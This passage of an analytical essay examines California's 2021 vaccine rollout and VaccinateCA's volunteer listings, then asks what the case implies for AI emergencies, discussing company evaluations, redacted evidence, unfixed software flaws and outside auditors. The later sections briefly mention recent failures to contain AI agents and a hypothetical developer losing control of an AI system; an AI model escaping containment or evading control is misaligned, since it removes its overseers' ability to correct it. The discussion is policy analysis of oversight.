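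This assumes there is a dose for everyone. If each site has only 10 doses that day, both run out after an hour and 20 people go home unvaccinated. Information could save some of them the trip or change which 20 people get the vaccine, but it couldn't increase the number vaccinated. With 20 doses at each site, hidden queues would leave 10 doses unused at the quiet one, while visible queues would allow all 40 to be used. A list increases the number of people vaccinated only if some site would otherwise have doses left over.

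The example also shows why officials might want to stop people switching sites. When each site has 10 doses, all 10 people at the quiet site are sure to get one. Once everyone can see this, people with cars and free mornings will drive over and take some of those doses. McKenzie agrees that many Californians would travel the length of the state for a vaccine. A residency restriction, which limits doses to people living in a given county or postal area, protects the locals. If the quiet site has more doses than the locals need, the same restriction leaves the extra doses unused.

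### Reserving doses for disadvantaged areas

California's largest equity policy began in March 2021, so it can't have caused the January backlog. The California Governor's Office announced in *California Leads with Public Health and Vaccine Equity* (2021) that the state would set aside 40% of doses for the communities the pandemic had hit hardest. Once those communities had received two million doses, counties could reopen businesses at somewhat higher infection rates.

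*The integration of health equity into policy to reduce disparities* (Kwan, Vargo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked. Officials ranked postal areas by the Healthy Places Index, which combines 25 measures of local conditions such as housing, transport and access to health care. The lowest-scoring quarter got 40% of the vaccine and each of the other quarters got 20%. The index leaves out race, which state law bars officials from using to set policy.

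Officials could defend this as a way of saving lives as well as making the rollout fairer. In June 2020, the death rate in the least advantaged quarter was about five times that in the most advantaged, without adjusting for age. By March 2021, older people and those with certain medical conditions had already been offered vaccine, so the state was mostly dividing doses among people at lower risk.

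Kwan and colleagues cite a 2024 Health Affairs evaluation, led by Christopher Hoover, which estimated that the policy averted 679 deaths and 10,248 hospitalisations over eight months. Hoover worked for the state health department, according to Health Affairs' *Christopher Hoover on How Vaccine Targeting in California Improved Equity* (2024), so this wasn't an outside assessment. A bigger problem is that the 679 deaths are only those averted in the favoured quarter. People in the other three quarters had to wait longer than they would have under an even split of 25% each, and some may have died as a result. The policy may still have saved lives overall, because the favoured areas had higher death rates, but the net number must be lower than 679 if the delay caused any deaths elsewhere.

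*Geographically-targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths* modelled vaccination policies in California and Minnesota. Opening vaccination to all adults in the neighbourhoods with the most deaths generally did better than going by age alone, but only if it also reached more older residents rather than just adding younger adults. Reaching older people mattered because they accounted for most deaths. UCSF Department of Epidemiology and Biostatistics' *Place-Based Vaccine Distribution* calculated that perfectly vaccinating everyone aged 65 or older from the start would have prevented 73% of California's COVID-19 deaths up to November 2020.

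The policy's effect on vaccination rates was uneven. PPIC's *Improving COVID Vaccine Equity in California* found that the gap between areas with many and few Latino residents narrowed considerably after mid-April, when everyone aged 16 or older became eligible. High-poverty areas still trailed low-poverty ones by about 17 percentage points. The Milbank Memorial Fund argued that California had disproved the idea that equity hinders efficiency. It based this partly on the state's rank of 18th in the country, which doesn't show how California would have done without the policy.

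McKenzie also objects to the priority tiers, which he says reflected lobbying. Veterinarians got into the first tier as health care workers, and teachers came ahead of severely disabled people while most schools were closed. But some occupations did carry exceptional risk. In a submission to the California Department of Public Health, the UFW Foundation, a farm workers' organisation, cites a 59% rise in mortality among Latino food and agriculture workers. The foundation believes giving farm workers priority saved many lives, although most counties were slow to do it.

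### Residency rules and threats to licences

McKenzie's more serious charge is that the rules stranded doses and hurt the people they were supposed to help. Clinics in disadvantaged areas often asked for proof of address. People with informal or frequently changing housing often lacked the up-to-date ID or bank letter that well-off patients had, so clinics turned some of them away in their own neighbourhoods. He also describes a county with plenty of vaccine that had moved on to tier 1C while people in 1B just across the county line could get none. Some counties kept their restrictions well after the state had opened vaccination to all adults.

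This is plausible, and the second example is a case in which a ban on switching wastes doses. But neither McKenzie nor any other source used here names the county or estimates how many doses were stranded.

On 28 December 2020 Governor Newsom warned anyone who skipped the line, "you will lose your license". McKenzie takes this as a threat to the doctors and pharmacists giving the injections, because anyone with a medical licence was already at the front of the line. His callers heard from many pharmacists who had doses and no takers but would not vaccinate people in the next tier for fear of losing their jobs. KFF Health News' *California Counties ‘Flying the Plane as We Build It’* reports that the state was also pressing county health departments to stop people skipping the line.

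McKenzie leaves out how soon the state changed its message. Ten days after Newsom's warning, the California Department of Public Health publicly told providers, in *State Issues Recommendations to Local Health Departments and Providers* (2021), that they could offer doses to lower tiers when demand from higher ones fell or doses were about to expire. VaccinateCA made its first calls a week later, so if pharmacists were still afraid, the guidance either hadn't reached them or hadn't convinced them.

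By late January, providers could also get into trouble for using vaccine too slowly. A letter from the California Department of Public Health (2021) on 22 January allowed officials to take back vaccine from any provider that had left more than 35% of its stock unused for over a week. The provider would have 24 hours to submit a plan for using the rest within 96 hours of the notice. This gave pharmacists a reason to use doses quickly, but the rule relied on accurate data. A clinic with Yolo County's reporting problem could have lost vaccine even if it had used more than 65% of its stock.

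McKenzie doesn't believe that discarded doses, a common complaint, contributed much to the shortage. Once staff had opened a vial, they had to use all five or ten doses within hours, and some threw the leftovers away when nobody eligible was around. He thinks this was indefensible and praises Israel for giving leftover doses to anyone nearby.

### Failing at the goal, or pursuing another one

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Key Mostly Outward-Facing Facts From the Story of VaccinateCA*, accepts nearly all of McKenzie's facts but interprets them differently. He points out that McKenzie is repeatedly surprised by how little priority institutions gave to preventing illness and death, and argues that someone with an accurate picture of them wouldn't keep being surprised in the same direction. He thinks the institutions were pursuing other goals, not trying and failing to save as many lives as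 possible.

McKenzie and Mowshowitz disagree most clearly about the queues. McKenzie thinks that people who care about equity should let patients switch queues, because this helps those left behind. Mowshowitz calls this "exactly backwards". He thinks such people care mainly about the gap between favoured and unfavoured groups, and about being seen to care, so they object to anything that gets privileged people vaccinated faster. His best evidence is McKenzie's report that some potential funders said they might consider saving lives in the wrong demographic proportions worse than not doing the project at all.

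If officials wanted to save lives but were bad at it, we would expect them to change course when they learned that doses were sitting unused. They did so in January. They loosened the tiers, opened vaccination to everyone aged 65 or older, threatened to take vaccine from slow providers and moved to a system based mainly on age. Groups representing essential workers and disabled people complained that the state was putting speed ahead of fairness, but Ghaly called that a "false choice".

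Mowshowitz's reading therefore fits the funders better than the state's health officials. It may also fit the counties that kept residency restrictions after vaccine became plentiful, although inertia would also explain why they did. McKenzie partly agrees with Mowshowitz, since he also accuses California of choosing "the appearance of equity over saving lives". They differ mainly in that McKenzie attributes much of the rest, such as the missing inventory data, to incompetence.

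### How many lives VaccinateCA saved

McKenzie's essay credits the project with helping health care providers save "many thousands of lives". He measures its work in dose-days, where one dose-day is one dose given one day earlier than it otherwise would have been. His rule of thumb is that early in the rollout, 10,000 dose-days saved one life:

lives saved = doses × days gained / 10,000

If the call about the San Bernardino error moved 500 doses forward by ten days, it gained 5,000 dose-days, enough to save an expected half a life. McKenzie believes that the Google partnership gained "many millions" of dose-days, and each million would save 100 lives at the same rate. In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a "high four-figure" number of lives saved, which would require 50 to 100 million dose-days, or 7 to 14 million people each vaccinated a week earlier.

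Each dose left unused for a day loses one dose-day. By the state's figures, California's unused stock from 9 January to 6 February adds up to about 51 million dose-days, or about 5,100 lives by McKenzie's rule. The delay was clearly worth a lot of effort to fix. But VaccinateCA would have had to eliminate all of it, including the part due to second-dose reserves and injections missing from the records, to reach even the bottom of Patel's range in those four weeks. Any total in that range would have to come mostly from later months and other states.

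The rule of one life saved per 10,000 dose-days is generous for those months. On 3 February 2021, California reported 379 COVID-19 deaths in a population of 40 million, or about one for every 105,000 people. If 73% of the dead were among the state's roughly six million residents aged 65 or older, that group's daily risk was about one in 22,000. The rule is therefore reasonable for very old patients in midwinter, or if it includes infections that vaccinated people would have passed on, but its estimate is too high for a healthy 30-year-old in May. McKenzie writes that a community's first doses save hundreds of times as many lives as the same number given months later.

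VaccinateCA's users may also have displaced other patients. A user who found an appointment through the project may have got vaccinated a week sooner, but if someone else would have taken that appointment, the dose was not given any sooner. In that case, the project saved lives only if its user was at greater risk than the person who missed out.

A proper estimate would start with how many people used the listings, their ages, and how many then got vaccinated at a site they had found there. Google has not published its share of this data. Website visits would not capture all the use. A lawyer McKenzie met, for example, used the data to arrange appointments for more than 70 other people. It would be harder to work out when each dose would have been used without the project. The early call queue might help, because VaccinateCA initially chose which pharmacies to call partly at random. With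 daily stock records, a researcher could check whether pharmacies called early used their doses faster than those called later, and whether neighbouring pharmacies slowed down. Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate.

### Other volunteer projects

VaccinateCA also gives a flattering picture of volunteer efforts. McKenzie says many similar groups in other states, including VaccinateNJ, struggled with exhausted volunteers and very little money. The Illinois site, run by Eli Coustan, a programmer in middle school, lasted long enough to feed its results into VaccinateCA's national data. Facebook groups of "vaccine seekers" booked appointments for strangers, and a few individuals reportedly arranged several hundred each. This helped the people they booked for, but it relied on spare time and skill with clumsy websites. When every appointment was going to be filled anyway, it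 mostly changed who got one.

The California group had money and contacts that most of the others lacked, and it still had to close early. Comparing it with My Turn means comparing one of the most successful volunteer efforts with an official system that had to serve the whole state. A fairer comparison would include the volunteer sites that stalled, but few people have written about those at length.

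## What the case can say about AI emergencies

Few people have used VaccinateCA to argue about artificial intelligence. The clearest example is Sentinel, a small forecasting group founded by Nuño Sempere that watches for signs of coming catastrophes and hopes to organise responses to them. McKenzie and Dave Kasten, a VaccinateCA volunteer, have both since talked about AI, but neither appears to have offered the vaccine search as a model for an AI emergency.

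### Sentinel and the volunteers who turned to AI

In October 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten awarded Sempere $50,000 for disaster forecasting and response. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says Sentinel models its response work on groups like VaccinateCA, though the disasters it lists are pandemics and wars.

Sentinel itself connects the case to AI. In a fundraising post it published a month later, Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere (2025) predicted that AI would make dangers more common and faster-moving, leaving people less time to notice a threat and act. In calm periods, Sentinel monitors the news and publishes a weekly brief. In a crisis, it aims for "fast, permissionless action, like that of VaccinateCA". Like McKenzie, Sur and Sempere think nobody was responsible for the vaccine search, though they emphasize discarded doses more than he does.

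The response side of Sentinel is still mostly a plan. Sur and Sempere wrote that they had given it less attention that year for lack of money and had not yet funded it. They had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget. They wanted $130,000 for an alert system that would also record volunteers' skills, $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response, $45,000 for three drills, and $100,000 for a reserve to spend within 24 hours of a crisis. With that reserve, a future project like VaccinateCA would be spared much of its early fundraising.

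Sentinel's history suggests that foreseeing a crisis is easier than responding to it. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, Sempere recalls that he and a colleague foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made about $19,000 on prediction markets but were disappointed that they couldn't help enough people leave or affect the outcome. Sentinel later had warning of Iran's strikes on Israel a week before and again the day before. It convened part of its response team, but the team took no action. VaccinateCA had no forecasters, but on its first morning it had useful work that anyone with a phone could do.

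Kasten, a management consultant at McKinsey when he volunteered, later went into AI policy. He consulted for ControlAI, a London nonprofit, and is now head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' hacking abilities and whether people can control the most advanced models. He and McKenzie discussed the project on McKenzie's podcast, in *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*. When they reached AI, they talked about lobbying. Kasten advised people who expect important AI decisions soon to start practising policy work now. McKenzie told them to write proper white papers, because officials can pass around and approve a document but not a consensus on Twitter. Both men want technologists to build relationships with government before they need them. Sentinel, which wants to be able to act without permission, took almost the opposite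 lesson from the case.

McKenzie's other remarks on AI came in the October 2025 interview with alethios, when he was asked whether government would become more centralised. He expects it will. The usual argument for local government is that only people close to a problem can understand it. If machines can supply almost unlimited understanding, he said, a small team in Washington could do work that once took 30,000 people across the country, and some of those teams will want the power that comes with it. He did not mention emergencies.

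His prediction can still be tested against the vaccine search. AI callers could presumably have replaced the human agents, but governments could already afford the agents and never hired them. More machine intelligence would have helped process the pharmacists' answers, but somebody would still have had to decide to question the pharmacists.

### Why a small group might act first

The argument for the analogy starts from divided responsibility. In an online question session, *Patrick McKenzie AMA*, McKenzie (2022) wrote that perhaps no individual anywhere thought they were ultimately responsible for vaccine administration. He endorsed another participant's description of how some technology companies avoid this by naming a "directly responsible individual", exactly one person who has to get the job done and has the authority to make the decisions. Advanced AI has no such person either. Companies,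 outside evaluators and government agencies each handle part of it, so a danger could go unnoticed even if they all did their jobs, as the unused doses did in San Bernardino County.

A small group can start on a neglected task while larger institutions are still deciding who is responsible for it. VaccinateCA published its first listings within a day, and Google adopted its data about seven weeks later. McKenzie told alethios that one strength of the American system was that the volunteers could begin informally and earn official partners through their results. He added that the work would have gone much faster inside a government or a large technology company.

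Some people in AI policy want permanent institutions to have similar qualities. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* for organisations inside and outside government that can adapt to new information, have the legitimacy and capacity to act on it, and keep mistakes fixable.

VaccinateCA does not clearly support the case for preparing a group in advance, because nobody had prepared it. But its founders already had savings, software skills, and friends at Google. Sentinel's alert system and reserve fund are an attempt to put similar resources in place before an emergency. That could make a response faster, if there is useful work for the volunteers to do.

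### Could outsiders simply ask?

VaccinateCA needed facts that thousands of pharmacists knew and had little reason to hide, and it could get them in more than one way. On the podcast, McKenzie says that the federal COVID-19 system inherited a promise the government had made to pharmacies around 2012 not to share their flu-vaccine stock data. He says changing the contracts would have taken about 18 months. The volunteers could get around the promise by phoning pharmacists.

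Many of the most important facts about advanced AI are known only inside a few companies, and outsiders have no comparable way to get them. Neither McKenzie nor Sentinel has made this comparison, but a recent assessment of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, illustrates it. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to make this estimate. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment.

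Outsiders also could not rely on what Anthropic had chosen to publish. In a separate review that month, METR said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. After a discussion of recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said more broadly that voluntary company reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally.

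VaccinateCA also had a clear right to publish what it learned. When team members worried about embarrassing California, McKenzie told them they were in effect "a very specialized newspaper" printing facts, which the First Amendment protects. An AI evaluator that depends on a company for access, by contrast, may have to accept limits on what it can publish.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers speed up. If so, publishing it might have made the problem worse. Publishing a list of pharmacies carried no comparable risk. But outsiders can't judge whether the redactions were justified without seeing what Anthropic removed.

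Staying on good terms with the people who have the information would also be harder. McKenzie wrote that he spent about 200 days avoiding any public remark that a newspaper could quote as criticism of the government, because he thought such a remark would lead to deaths. VaccinateCA could still publish a useful list of pharmacies under that constraint, but an evaluator that finds a company has understated a risk has to say so to do its job.

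### Is there a remedy waiting?

The vaccine already existed, and the volunteers only had to help people find it. A second comparison, which neither McKenzie nor Sentinel has made either, looks closer to this at first. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software. On those figures, about 4% had been fixed.

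This resembles vaccine waiting in freezers, because in both cases something valuable arrived faster than people could use it. The low percentage might also be partly due to incomplete records, as California's was, if some maintainers have made fixes that the ledger doesn't yet show.

A vaccine dose is ready to use, but a flaw report creates more work. A maintainer has to understand the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, and users have to install it. The maintainers already know about the reported flaws, so a public list of them wouldn't save much time, and publishing the technical details too early could help attackers.

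Volunteers might do more good by contacting maintainers whose fixes seemed stuck, asking what was causing the delay and finding programmers to help. This would be more like the call that uncovered the San Bernardino error than like the website. It would also need much more skilled labour than phoning pharmacies did.

Some of the worst emergencies may have no remedy for volunteers to distribute, however fast and well organised they are. One example would be a developer losing control of an AI system when nobody knows how to regain it. Volunteers might still spread warnings or help people prepare, but the vaccine case offers little evidence about how well that would work.

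### Time and the cost of mistakes

VaccinateCA could risk publishing quickly because it could correct mistakes quickly. Most mistakes led to a wasted call or trip. The website gave health professionals a number to call or text if a listing was wrong. According to McKenzie, texts went straight into the team's chat channel, calls rang on his own mobile phone, and someone dealt with the correction immediately. When a member of the public reported an error, the team treated the report as a reason to phone the pharmacy again.

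A mistaken warning about AI could do more damage than a mistaken vaccine listing. If a hospital responded by shutting down software it relied on, correcting the warning an hour later wouldn't undo the delays to patients. Volunteers would therefore need to check more before publishing, and would lose some of their advantage in speed.

The vaccine shortage also lasted long enough for the project to improve by adding call centres and later a national site. In a three-day emergency, a similar group might still be organising its volunteers when the danger passed. It would have more time to organise and improve if the problem developed slowly. The acceleration that METR measured developed over months, and fixing thousands of software flaws may also take months.

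These conditions are easiest to meet when the damage from AI is visible to the public. Suppose an AI-assisted attack disabled the computers of many pharmacies across a state. Staff at each pharmacy would know whether they could still fill prescriptions, most would probably tell a caller, and patients could go elsewhere. Volunteers could publish a useful list within a day. They would be much less able to find out what had gone wrong inside the company whose AI the attackers had used.

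### Auditors and the whole problem

The newest American arrangements deal with access more directly than volunteers could. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for all AI. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), discusses the accord's voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so they may hire some auditors before those auditors know exactly what to check.

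An auditor with good access could see evidence that no volunteer could get by telephone, but much depends on whether auditors are independent of the companies that will hire them. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* raises a related concern about a separate measure, Executive Order 14409, which it says combines the roles of setting standards for frontier models and verifying them, leaving no outside experts to catch errors. It suggests using federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, which would also keep companies from choosing their own.

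Even an independent auditor would not be the directly responsible individual for the whole problem, by the standard McKenzie endorsed. Each auditor would presumably examine one company's controls, so all six could report favourably while a danger developed between the companies or among their customers. Nothing announced so far appears to give an auditor the authority to order a fix or organise a public response.

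The White House task force is a more plausible candidate because it deals with all six companies, but its announced deadlines concern the companies' internal arrangements. Arnold also asked for well-defined government response capabilities before the next major incident, and hiring auditors does not create those. Someone with the staff and authority to act would still have to look for problems that no single company had reported.
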